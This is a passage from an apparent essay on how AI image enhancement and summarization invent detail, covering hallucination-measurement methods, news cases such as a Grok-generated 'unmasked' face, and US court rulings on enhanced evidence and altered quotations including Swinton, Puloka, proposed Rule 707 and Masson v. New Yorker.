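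Several frames of one scene can also help if the camera moved slightly between them. Suppose the first frame averages pixels a and b to 100, and the second, shifted by one pixel, averages b and its neighbour c to 120. If c belongs to a wall of known brightness, 100, then b must be 140 and a must be 60. If c is unknown, the ambiguity remains, because adding t to a and c while subtracting it from b changes neither average. The examiner also needs to know the shift accurately, and the subject has to keep still. A second frame from exactly the same position only measures the average of a and b again, so it can reduce noise but cannot resolve the ambiguity.

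Additional observations can also reveal false detail. In *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024), a model that restores galaxy images produced a few star-like points from observations made at a single time. The points were absent from much deeper data that combined several observations. The input was slightly brighter at those spots, so the model may have sharpened noise or a cosmic-ray hit instead of inventing stars from nothing.

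Outside knowledge about the particular scene can determine the missing detail. If an investigator knows that the pair was either (60, 140) or (50, 130), an average of 100 rules out the second. Similarly, a blurred license plate might be readable if only four cars had access to the garage. Knowing what license plates or faces usually look like rarely narrows the choice that far.

### Measuring false detail

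Bhadra and colleagues used the null space to map errors in reconstructed medical images. Their method splits a reconstruction into a part that the measurements determine and a part that they do not. Suppose the scanner recorded only the average of two values, which was 100. The true values were (140, 60), and the software returned (70, 150). The output splits into (110, 110) plus (−40, 40). Anyone with the recording can see that the first part is 10 too high, because it should have been (100, 100). Only someone who knows the true values can tell that the second part should have been (40, −40).

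One study used simulated brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which runs faster if the scanner skips some measurements. The simulation kept about a third of the data, and a neural network trained on 2,500 images of adult brains reconstructed the rest. On other adult brains, the network produced visibly less false structure in the null space, the component of an image that the measurements don't capture, than two methods that learn from no training images. Its advantage largely disappeared on images of children's brains, which came from different scanners.

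Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration have since built a method that doesn't require a mathematical model of the scanner, described in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It cuts each restored scan into small patches and compares every patch with the true scan at successively finer levels of detail. If the two stop matching at too coarse a level, the method flags the patch as a possible hallucination. When two models enlarged CT scans fourfold, one scored better on two standard measures of image error, yet the method flagged more of its patches, 502 against 451 out of 12,032. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

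In the same experiment, the two trained models did much better than bicubic resizing, with about 4% of their patches flagged compared with 36.8%. The method counts lost structures as well as invented ones, and bicubic resizing loses many. A trained model's guesses can therefore be far more accurate than a blur, at least on scans similar to its training data. But a reader can see when a scan is blurred. Kc and colleagues describe a restored scan that showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one, an error that became apparent only by comparison with the true scan.

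For ordinary photographs, standard image-quality measures correlate only weakly with what people regard as hallucination. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) shrank 90 photographs, had six generative models enlarge them fourfold, and asked 200 people to rate the false or altered content in the 540 results. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.01 with SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, and 0.16 with PSNR, which is based on squared error.

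Their own method reached 0.62. A vision-language model writes questions and answers about the original, such as what a sign says, and the method measures how much less likely each answer becomes when the model is given the enlarged version instead. It then repeats the test in reverse, with questions written about the enlarged version. The first test mainly detects lost or altered content and the second detects additions, much like recall and precision for a summary.

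What counts as a hallucination depends on the image's purpose. *Hallucination Score* allows new texture that would not look out of place to a viewer. That is reasonable for a phone's digital zoom, but in an investigation a believable false detail is more dangerous than an obvious one. Expert labels do not fully settle the question either, because experts often disagree about which details in a restored image are hallucinated, according to *HalluGen* (2025).

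All these methods need the true image, except for the measured half of Bhadra and colleagues' maps. They can show how often a tool invents detail in test cases, but they can't identify the false detail in a photograph when no better version of it exists.

### An invented face in the news

In January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that within hours of the shooting, social media users were sharing a picture of the agent without his mask. The picture appeared to come from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which users had asked to "unmask" him. An expert told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details".

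A mask leaves even more to guess than a blur. A blurred recording still fixes the average of neighbouring pixels, but the video recorded nothing of the skin behind the mask, so those pixels could have had any value. The eyes and forehead could narrow the possibilities a little, but many people with similar eyes and foreheads differ in the rest of the face.

Posts attached the name Steve Grove to the picture. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that the posts pointed to a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, and rated the claim false. Gizmodo reported that messages flooded his Facebook account, and that the rumour may have started with the head of a Minneapolis newspaper, who has the same name. The wrong name may therefore not have come from the picture, although the picture gave people a face to attach to it.

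A less serious case occurred in New Zealand in September 2026, when Auckland police posted a photograph of a recovered Fender bass worth NZ$4,299. Commenters mocked them because the photograph showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. According to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, a staff member had used AI because the bass looked "too blurry". The tool had supplied a plausible but incorrect logo.

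### Gaps in a text

For a summarizer, y is the source text and x is everything a reader might want to know about the events. The item about the Mill Street bridge is consistent with 3,000 cars crossing each day and with 12,000, just as an average of 100 is consistent with (60, 140) and (140, 60). A summary could therefore give either figure without contradicting the item. Entailment is a stricter test because a claim must be true in every case that fits the source, and no traffic figure is.

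Even a cautious image upsampler must give every pixel a value, but a summary can leave out the traffic altogether and still read well. The two tradeoff theorems concern outputs that should pass for complete originals, so they do not imply that a readable summary must contain inventions. Cohen and colleagues mention text only as a possible extension, and squared error has no obvious counterpart for claims.

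A model is again under pressure to guess when someone asks for a complete-looking document from an incomplete source, such as a full report from a few notes. Suppose noise covers the dose in a recording of a medical consultation, and 70% of patients on the drug take 10 mg while the rest take 20 mg. A model that always writes "10 mg" will produce natural transcripts, but the dose will be wrong for the 30% of patients who take 20 mg. Writing "[inaudible]" looks less polished, but it is never wrong, and the clinician can see that the dose needs checking.

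A model's training sometimes leaves only one reasonable way to fill in a missing detail. A green jacket in an article about Jack Nicklaus almost certainly means a Masters title. But if an article about a bridge omits how much traffic it carries, general knowledge about bridges leaves thousands of possible figures. A summarizer can state the title and a traffic figure in the same confident tone, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell which one was a guess.

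## How courts have judged enhanced photographs and video

Guessed detail in an enhanced video looks as convincing to jurors as recorded detail. In the United States, a judge therefore decides first whether jurors may see the video. No federal rule specifically covers enhanced images, so judges apply general rules on authentication, copies and expert testimony. An exhibit can satisfy one of these rules and fail another.

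### Authentication, copies and experts

Authentication is the easiest requirement to meet. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". An examiner who brightened a video could explain the adjustment and play the original and brightened versions.

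Rule 901(a) requires a party to show that an exhibit is what the party claims it is. If a generative tool has sharpened a face in an image, the image is authentic when the party presents it as the program's output, but not when the party presents it as what the camera recorded.

A second rule, Rule 1003, generally lets a party use a duplicate in place of the original, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the substitution would be unfair. Iowa's Supreme Court applied a similar state rule in *State v. Amyda*, which Brown (2026) describes in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. The defendant objected to a copied video of a sexual assault because AI can produce convincing fakes. He had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court upheld its use.

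Rule 1001(e) defines a duplicate as a counterpart that "accurately reproduces the original". Criminal Legal News accepts that a brightened copy often qualifies because it preserves the captured data, even though nearly all its pixel values change. It argues that the output of a generative upscaler does not qualify, and that defense lawyers should call it a reconstruction. It also warns them against relying on the copying rules alone, because a judge may consider those rules satisfied if the prosecution has already produced the original file. The main dispute is then about reliability.

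Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules, describes this threshold as significantly higher than the one for authenticity.

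Courts have two main tests for scientific methods:

- **Frye.** Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), the method must have gained general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. Some states, including Washington, still use this test.
- **Daubert.** Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge may consider general acceptance along with peer review, testing, the known error rate, and standards for how people carry out the method. Federal courts and most states use this test. SWGDE notes that the five considerations are guidelines, not requirements.

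Frye depends on what a profession thinks of a method. Daubert lets the judge ask how often the method is wrong, which matters most for a new tool that few professionals have used.

### The first enhanced images in court

In *Nooner v. State* (1995), the Arkansas Supreme Court allowed enhanced stills from a videotape. Several people had worked on them, and each testified about their own part. One slowed the tape down to extract stills. Another softened the pixels to remove graininess. A third printed the pictures and, for one of them, "multiplied the pixels per square inch" and adjusted the brightness. The court considered both this process and the resulting pictures. It found no sign that the process had changed anyone's face, features or physique, or had added a person or object, and it did not object to the added pixels.

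In *State v. Hayden* (1998), an analyst photographed pieces of a bloody sheet and used software to filter out the fabric's colors and pattern so that the fingerprints stood out. The Washington Court of Appeals applied the Frye test and accepted the method because qualified experts did not seriously dispute it.

The court also credited the technique with "a zero percent margin of error". That figure is hard to believe, because a filter that removes a fabric's weave can also remove part of a fingerprint ridge. The court's other, better reasons were that anyone could check the result by eye against the unfiltered picture, and that another expert could repeat the work with a different camera and suitable software.

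### The bite marks in *Swinton*

The most detailed American opinion on enhanced photographs is the Connecticut Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *State of Connecticut v. Alfred Swinton*. Someone had strangled Carla Terry in Hartford in January 1991 and left crescent-shaped bruises on her breasts. A forensic dentist, Constantine Karazulas, testified that the bruises were bite marks made by Swinton. The jury convicted Swinton of murder, and he was sentenced to 60 years.

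The state had used two kinds of computer-processed exhibits. The first was a set of autopsy photographs of a bite mark, enhanced with a program called Lucis. Major Timothy Palmbach, who oversaw the state's forensic services, made the enhancements and explained them to the jury.

According to Palmbach, a photograph contains about 255 layers of contrast, but the eye can distinguish at most 32, or about one for every eight. Two patches of skin with brightness values of 120 and 124 may therefore look identical. If a program stretches a band of 32 levels across the whole scale, it multiplies differences within the band by eight, so the gap between the patches grows from 4 to 32 and becomes visible. The patented Lucis algorithm was more complicated, but Palmbach described a similar effect. Stretching the contrast also magnifies pores, hairs and film grain. Palmbach acknowledged that skin could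 look noisy, and he used a second control to suppress the finest detail.

The second kind of exhibit showed Swinton's teeth laid over the bite mark. Karazulas traced the biting edges from molds of the teeth. Gary Weddle, a chemistry professor, scanned the molds, the tracings and the photographs into a computer and superimposed them in Adobe Photoshop. In some overlays, he made the teeth translucent so that the bruise showed through. Weddle did not testify, but Karazulas had watched him work for seven or eight hours over two days.

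### Six guideposts

The state argued that the Lucis pictures were ordinary photographs, which a witness only has to verify as fair and accurate. The court disagreed. Enlarging a photograph makes its details bigger, it reasoned, while this enhancement revealed details that nobody could see before. It could not be sure how far the process had blurred the difference between "presenting evidence and creating evidence", so it chose the stricter treatment for both kinds of exhibit and adopted six factors from the legal literature on Rule 901:

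1. The field accepts the computer equipment as standard and competent, and it was in good working order.
2. Qualified people operated it.
3. They followed proper procedures for input and output.
4. The software was reliable.
5. The equipment was programmed and operated correctly.
6. The exhibit is properly identified as the output in question.

The court called these factors "guideposts" and declined to turn them into a mechanical test. A judge must weigh them, but not necessarily equally. In the terms used for AI constraints, they are a standard for the process. None of the six is a direct comparison of the enhanced picture with its source.

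The court discussed the first four factors in detail for the Lucis photographs. The table compares the evidence on those factors with the evidence the court had for the overlays.

| Factor | Lucis photographs | Photoshop overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted equipment | Forensic experts had used Lucis on fingerprints, bloodstains, footwear marks and bite marks | Palmbach had read papers on Photoshop in bite-mark analysis, which did not prove that it was standard practice |
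| Qualified operator | Palmbach had long forensic experience and testified himself | Weddle did not testify, and Karazulas had "no skill or experience" with the program |
| Proper procedures | Palmbach repeated the enhancement for the jury on a laptop | Karazulas could describe only what he had seen on the screen |
| Reliable software | One test on a known bite mark; marketing papers and an article that called Lucis free of artifacts | Palmbach testified that Photoshop could cut, crop and paste parts of an image |

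Palmbach did not know the Lucis algorithm or how it sorted the layers of contrast, and he had seen no published error rate. The court admitted the photographs anyway, because he knew enough about the process for the defense to cross-examine him. It did not require testimony from a programmer, which seems reasonable, since few radiologists could write the software that produces their scans. But a witness who cannot explain how a tool works needs good evidence that it is reliable, and the evidence for Lucis was weak.

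The only test Palmbach described used a bite mark that Karazulas had made on his own arm. They photographed it, enhanced the photograph and compared the two versions. A tool that gives misleading results in one case out of three would pass a single test like this two times in three. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure.

Palmbach also compared the enhanced and unenhanced photographs in front of the jury, which the court considered important. But the court explained in a footnote that such a comparison isn't enough for bite marks, because dental matching depends on millimeters and a distortion too small for a juror to notice could still create or destroy a match.

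Karazulas helped Palmbach decide when the picture was "appropriately enhanced", and the court counted his presence in the state's favor. But Karazulas already believed that Swinton was the biter, and an examiner who helps choose the settings may stop adjusting when the picture looks right to him. A complete log would record the final settings but not why he preferred them.

### Why the overlays failed

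The state argued that the overlays had to be accurate because the photographs and dental tracings they combined were each accurate. The trial judge accepted this, reasoning that a dental expert could judge whether the finished picture was right. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that he was wrong to admit the overlays.

Two faithful images can make a misleading composite if someone shifts, stretches or rotates one of them, and a change of a millimeter or two could make a mismatch look like a match. Karazulas had told Weddle not to alter the images, but he didn't know the program well enough to tell whether Weddle had complied. He answered "Judge, you got me" when the judge asked how the program made the teeth transparent. When the defense asked whether the computer had bent a flat image to allow for the curve of the breast, he suggested asking someone who knew computers.

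By his account, Karazulas would tell Weddle, as Weddle adjusted the opacity, "Hold it. That's it. That's what we need." They continued for two or three hours, until they had enough opacity to "move these edges to the marks". The defense needed to ask Weddle how much he had moved the edges and whether the teeth had stayed the same size.

The court still upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless. Karazulas had reached the same opinion in 1998, before he used either program, and Swinton's own dental expert had used the overlays to argue that the teeth did not match. The jury had also heard several witnesses describe incriminating statements by Swinton.

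### How the conviction collapsed

In 2017, sixteen years after the trial, a Connecticut court vacated the conviction. DNA tests on swabs from the bite marks had excluded Swinton, and Karazulas had withdrawn his opinion in a sworn statement, saying that he no longer believed with any certainty that Swinton's teeth had made the marks. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

The identification depended on four steps. Teeth had to leave a readable pattern in skin, the camera had to record it, the software had to bring it out, and Karazulas had to compare it correctly with the molds. The six factors tested only the third step, along with the computer work on the overlays. An error in the identification would therefore not by itself show that the court should have kept out the enhanced photographs.

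The DNA results show that the conclusion was wrong, but not which step failed. Nothing in the case shows that Lucis drew a false tooth mark, and the mistaken match did not depend on either program, because Karazulas had already matched the teeth in 1998. The fault more likely lies in bite-mark comparison itself. A 2023 NIST review found that the data do not support the assumptions behind the method, including that skin accurately records the pattern of someone's teeth.

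The software may still have made the error more persuasive. Karazulas testified that Photoshop had, "if anything", made his conclusion stronger, and the defense complained that he had gone from a few general similarities to fifteen unique characteristics. A clearer picture can give an expert more points to match and a jury more to look at, even if matching them proves nothing.

The court never had to examine the inference properly. The defense filed two motions to test the bite-mark testimony under Connecticut's version of Daubert, but withdrew them for "legal and strategic reasons". When the defense argued on appeal that bite-mark evidence was generally unreliable, the court cited earlier decisions that had accepted it. A summary can go wrong in the same way if it reports a laboratory result faithfully but readers draw a conclusion that the result doesn't justify.

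### Presenting evidence and creating it

The Connecticut Supreme Court returned to the difference between presenting and creating evidence in *State v. Melendez* (2009), a drug case in which police surveillance footage had been copied to a DVD by computer. The court held that footage copied without alteration was not computer-generated evidence, so the state had to meet only the ordinary test for photographs and video, not the six factors for computer-generated evidence.

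This means courts don't need a hearing on every file conversion, but it leaves open what counts as creation. In *Swinton*, the court wrote that Lucis was "creating" part of the image to the extent that it revealed what had not been visible. By that definition, every useful enhancement creates evidence, including a brighter copy of a dark photograph. The definition is based on the effect on the viewer, regardless of where the detail came from. The difference between 120 and 124 was in the photograph before Palmbach made it visible. Twenty years later, a court in Washington considered a tool that added detail from elsewhere.

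### *Washington v. Puloka*

In September 2021, Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a bar in Des Moines, Washington. A bystander recorded about ten seconds of the confrontation on an iPhone. The video was blurry, and moving objects had blocky edges. Puloka claimed he had tried to calm the situation and then fired in self-defense. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a clearer version of the video, and the prosecution objected. The original was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, so the dispute concerned only the enhanced copy.

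The defense expert was a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He had processed the clip with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that uses machine learning to enlarge and sharpen footage, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know which videos the company had used to train its models, whether the models were generative, or whether forensic video analysts used the program.

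Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the state. Over the previous ten years he had made about 300 court appearances, divided roughly equally between the two sides. He made four main points about the enhanced copy:

- It had about 16 times as many pixels per frame as the original.
- Objects had changed shape and color.
- The program had both added information and removed some that the camera had recorded.
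- It had made proper forensic analysis of the enhanced video impossible.

To save space, a phone usually stores only some video frames as complete pictures. It builds the others from neighbouring frames, either earlier ones alone or frames on both sides. A frame built this way may partly repeat an older image, so an analyst who wants to know whether a hand really moved at a given moment needs to know which type of frame shows the movement. Topaz redrew every frame, which also removed the traces the analyst would have used to identify the frame types.

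The main problem was that the Topaz pixel values depended partly on footage of other scenes, which neither expert could identify. The sixteen-fold increase in pixels is the most quoted fact in the case, but it was the weakest of the four points, because bicubic enlargement can add just as many and the court in *Nooner* did not object to added pixels.

### The ruling

In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. He considered AI enhancement a novel technique, so the defense had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. The ruling largely depended on which community he chose. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, people in cinematography widely used the program. McCullough chose forensic video analysts instead, and found that they had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept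 it.

This was the right community, because the two groups want different things from a video. A filmmaker restoring old concert footage can accept invented details if they look natural, but a jury deciding whether a man reached for a gun cannot. Topaz Labs, the program's maker, made the same distinction. Resch quotes a company forum post from March 2024 that "strongly" advised against any forensic or legal use. In *Detail Versus Fidelity*, the company's chief executive gave similar advice in an interview with Cizek.

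McCullough also found that the video did not meet Washington's version of Rule 702. He ruled that it was not relevant, because the program's "opaque methods" produced the AI model's idea of what the footage ought to look like. He also ruled that the risk of confusing the jury outweighed any value the video had as evidence. Gizmodo quotes his concern that the video would lead to a "muddling of eyewitness testimony" and a time-consuming trial within a trial.

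If analysts could inspect the model and repeat every step, the objections about opacity and reproducibility would no longer apply, but the relevance objection would remain. To overcome it, the defense would need evidence that the model's predictions are usually right for footage like the bystander's.

The trial went ahead with the original video. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder* reports that he received life without parole in June. Criminal Legal News reported in its January 2026 issue that it knew of no appellate decision reversing the ruling and no published American decision approving generative enhancement as trial evidence. The ruling came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

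A later Arizona case involved a video that AI had generated from scratch. At Gabriel Horcasitas's sentencing for manslaughter, the victim's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. An appeals court threw out the sentence in September 2026 (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), the court found the video unreliable and objected to the trial judge relying on it.

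The likeness had said it was a version of the man "recreated through AI", so the family had disclosed how they made it. It had also claimed to be "a true representation" of who he had been. A label can keep viewers from mistaking a generated video for a recording, but it does not make the words those of the person shown.

### Does general acceptance favor old methods?

Critics of the Frye test can point out that every method starts without general acceptance. Courts may exclude a good tool for years if they wait for a profession to approve it while the profession waits for evidence that courts will allow it. Forensic analysts who make a living from established methods may also have an interest in keeping out a program that a filmmaker can buy.

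The objection is stronger for enhancement than it first appears, because a widely accepted method can be less accurate than the alternatives. Forensic analysts have accepted bicubic resizing for decades, yet it did far worse than two trained models in Kc and colleagues' test on CT scans. A court that considered only acceptance could admit the blurrier, less accurate version of an image and exclude the better one.

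Courts had accepted bite-mark comparison for years when Karazulas testified, and it helped convict an innocent man. General acceptance is therefore a poor substitute for an error rate, because relying on it can let in unreliable methods as well as keep out reliable ones.

Still, this does not show that *Puloka* was wrongly decided. The exhibit would have done no better under Daubert:

| Daubert consideration | What the defense had for Topaz Video AI |
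|---|---|
| Testing | No validation tests |
| Error rate | None |
| Peer review | None by forensic video analysts |
| Standards for its use | None; SWGDE had advised caution with machine-learning methods |
| General acceptance | Among filmmakers, but not forensic analysts |

The results on CT scans would not have filled these gaps either, because the defense had no comparable test of Topaz on blurry phone footage.

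New methods can still pass the Frye test. In *Hayden*, a court in the same state as *Puloka* applied that test and accepted digital enhancement of fingerprints when it was still fairly new to courtrooms. NASA had developed image enhancement in the late 1960s and early 1970s to repair pictures from spacecraft, so the technology already had a long history. But the court also had a method that a second expert could repeat and a result that anyone could check against the original, neither of which the defense in *Puloka* could offer.

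*Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. Measured error rates would be a better reason to accept it than familiarity.

### Proposed Rule 707

In both *Swinton* and *Puloka*, the lawyers could question a witness about the software. The federal rules are less clear when AI output reaches the jury without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who only "pressed the button". In Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

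In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a human witness.

Some public commentators wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said AI evidence was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Others asked for advance notice to the opposing party, or for requirements separate from Rule 702. They also disagreed on whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it.

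The advisory committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The party offering the evidence must show that it:

- will help the jury or judge;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods; and
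- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The party must also give reasonable notice. It will usually need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, however, the judge may accept other proof of the last three requirements, such as convincing validation tests.

According to an explanatory note, judges would usually consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate.

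The draft would improve on both earlier cases by letting a party make up for a missing explanation with measurements. In *Swinton*, the court relied on one informal test to accept a witness who could not explain the algorithm. In *Puloka*, the court treated opacity as a serious defect in itself.

It is uncertain how often the draft rule would apply to enhanced images. It would not have governed *Puloka*, because the defense called an expert. In other cases, the better view is that a generative upscaler's output amounts to an opinion, because it is a prediction of what the camera would have recorded under better conditions. A court would surely want to question a human artist who had redrawn the blurry frames from experience. A party could still argue that a sharpened video is only a picture, and judges would have to settle the question because neither the draft nor its note mentions enhancement.

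The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first need evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft is meant for fakes, but "in part" could cover a genuine recording with a generated face. The committee sees no need to adopt it yet, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges said they had dealt with deepfake issues.

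Furman's report to the judiciary's Standing Committee for its June 3–4, 2026 meeting recommended no action on Rule 707 and proposed that technology experts and lawyers examine both drafts in the fall. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

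## How the law judges altered quotations and summaries

American law is more settled on altered words than on AI-generated images. The leading case on quotations is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1991. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after he turned against Freudian psychology. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him. In 1983 she published a long, unflattering profile of him in *The New Yorker*, much of it presented as his own words. Masson sued for libel, and the case centered on six passages that did not match the tapes.

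Malcolm had written that she quoted Masson "almost word for word", and that the "almost" referred only to corrected syntax. She also said that some conversations were not taped, and that she had typed up her notes of them and discarded the handwritten originals. Masson denied that she had taken any such notes. The case reached the Supreme Court before any trial, so the justices had to assume he was right wherever the tapes did not show otherwise. They decided only whether a jury could find in his favor.

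### The line the Court refused to draw

As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm published something false and that she either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He proposed a bright-line rule that any knowing change to the words inside quotation marks, apart from corrections of grammar and syntax, would be enough to prove this.

The Court rejected this rule. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those who have a tape must add punctuation and make rambling speech readable. Correcting an obvious slip, such as a wrong name, changes the words but keeps the meaning, while an exact quotation can distort the meaning if it is taken out of context. The justices also saw no way to separate "cleaning up" from other changes without asking what the statement means to a reasonable reader. They held that a deliberate alteration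 amounts to knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

The Supreme Court also rejected the appeals court's looser test, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson had said. It reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's, so a writer's interpretation does not belong inside them.

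Writers have more freedom outside quotation marks. In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), a magazine had summarized a government report on police brutality without saying that the events were allegations from a civil complaint. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine, and later explained in *Masson* that the writer had been interpreting an ambiguous source. An AI summary that presented allegations as facts in this way would still be unfaithful. The decision protected the press from lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what readers need from a summary.

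### The six passages

| Passage | On tape | In print | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | Senior analysts liked him in private but found him "much too junior" to be seen with | They enjoyed him in private "like an intellectual gigolo" | A jury could find a material change |
| "Sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; elsewhere, he planned "great parties" at Freud's house | The house would have been a center of scholarship, but also of "sex, women, fun" | A closer question, but still one for a jury |
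| "It sounded better" | He "just liked" the surname his grandfather had given up | He made it his middle name because "it sounded better" | Immaterial |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | He called psychoanalysis sterile at the end of a lecture because "it was true" | He "tacked on" the remark and did not know why | Material |
| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | No other analyst shared his position | Analysts would call him the greatest since Freud | Material |
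| "He had the wrong man" | He refused to keep silent for honor, to save face, or for a chance of getting his job back | He refused to keep silent for honor | Material |

Malcolm's changes included all three kinds of departure from a source. She added the phrase "intellectual gigolo" to a story that Masson did tell. The Court read the phrase as describing someone who gives up intellectual integrity for gain, whereas on tape Masson had complained only of low status. In the passage about the lecture, she substituted the lack of a reason for the reason he gave, which contradicts the source.

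Masson did say "he had the wrong man" on tape, but Malcolm cut part of what he was answering. In Masson's taped account, his former superior, Kurt Eissler, urged him to stay silent because it was honorable, because he would save face, and because the Archives might take him back in a few years. Malcolm kept only the appeal to honor, so Masson appeared to admit that he was the wrong man to ask for honorable conduct.

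The ruling on "it sounded better" is the most debatable. The Court reasoned that Malcolm had conveyed the gist, since Masson did take an abandoned family name as his middle name. But he had also told her that the name was "a return to the roots", and that his grandfather had dropped it to hide that he was Jewish. A biographer who relied on the printed quotation would get quite a different reason for the name change from the one Masson gave. The alteration may well be immaterial in a libel case, where the issue is harm to reputation, but material in a summary for that biographer.

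### "Lie a little, but not too much"

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, disagreed with the majority's test. White argued that if Malcolm knew Masson had not said the words, attributing them to him was a knowing falsehood, whatever they meant. Under the majority's standard, he complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He would not have rejected Masson's claim over any of the six passages, including "it sounded better", for lack of a knowing falsehood.

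White did not want a trial over every misquotation. If Malcolm had made up a quotation in which Masson said he wore contact lenses, a judge could still dismiss the case because nobody would think less of Masson for it. Under White's approach, courts apply a bright-line rule to decide whether the writer changed the words, and need judgment only to decide whether the change did harm. He pointed out that reporters who cannot remember the exact words can leave out the quotation marks.

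That reply fits a language model well when the source is a text, because the system can copy the exact words and a simple program can check the copy character by character. The majority's concerns still apply when the source is speech, because someone has to punctuate and tidy it. A check for matching words would also do little about "he had the wrong man", where the damage came from words that Malcolm left out. The part of the legal test about a writer's knowledge has no use in a faithfulness constraint, because a false quotation misleads readers whether or not anyone intended it.

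The two sides also disagreed about who should apply a standard. White thought the majority had let judges decide a question that belonged to jurors. Denniston (1991), in *Masson Ruling Sets Up Jury As Editor*, worried instead that jurors would now do an editor's job. An AI developer faces a similar choice about whether lawyers, clinicians or another model will judge which changes are material.

### Two juries, two answers

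The case went back for trial on five passages, which did not include "it sounded better". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1993), the first jury found all five quotations false and defamatory. The RCFP, a press freedom group, reported that the jury found only two of them fabricated and libelous. The jury could not agree on damages, and the judge ordered a new trial of the claims against Malcolm.

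In November 1994 a second jury decided for Malcolm on all five quotations, as the Ninth Circuit's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc* (1996) recounts. The jury found that Masson had not proved three false: "intellectual gigolo", "sex, women, fun" and "greatest analyst who ever lived". It considered "I don't know why I put it in" harmless to his reputation. On "he had the wrong man", it found that Malcolm had neither known it was false nor been reckless about whether it was. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict.

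Malcolm maintained that Masson had said the three unproved quotations at a breakfast in New York in May 1983, and the tapes could not settle whether he had. The jurors may have disagreed about what he said more than about what the changes meant, so their disagreement is weak evidence that "material" is too vague for juries to apply consistently. An AI summary of a fixed document avoids this problem because everyone can look at the same source.

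Masson also objected to a jury instruction that required him to prove a material change in his words. He argued that a wholly invented quotation has no original words to change. The Ninth Circuit replied that the requirement applied only to words the jury found he had spoken. A test for AI output needs the same distinction, because a claim with no counterpart in the source can't be compared with an original.

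### Summaries of records too long to read in court

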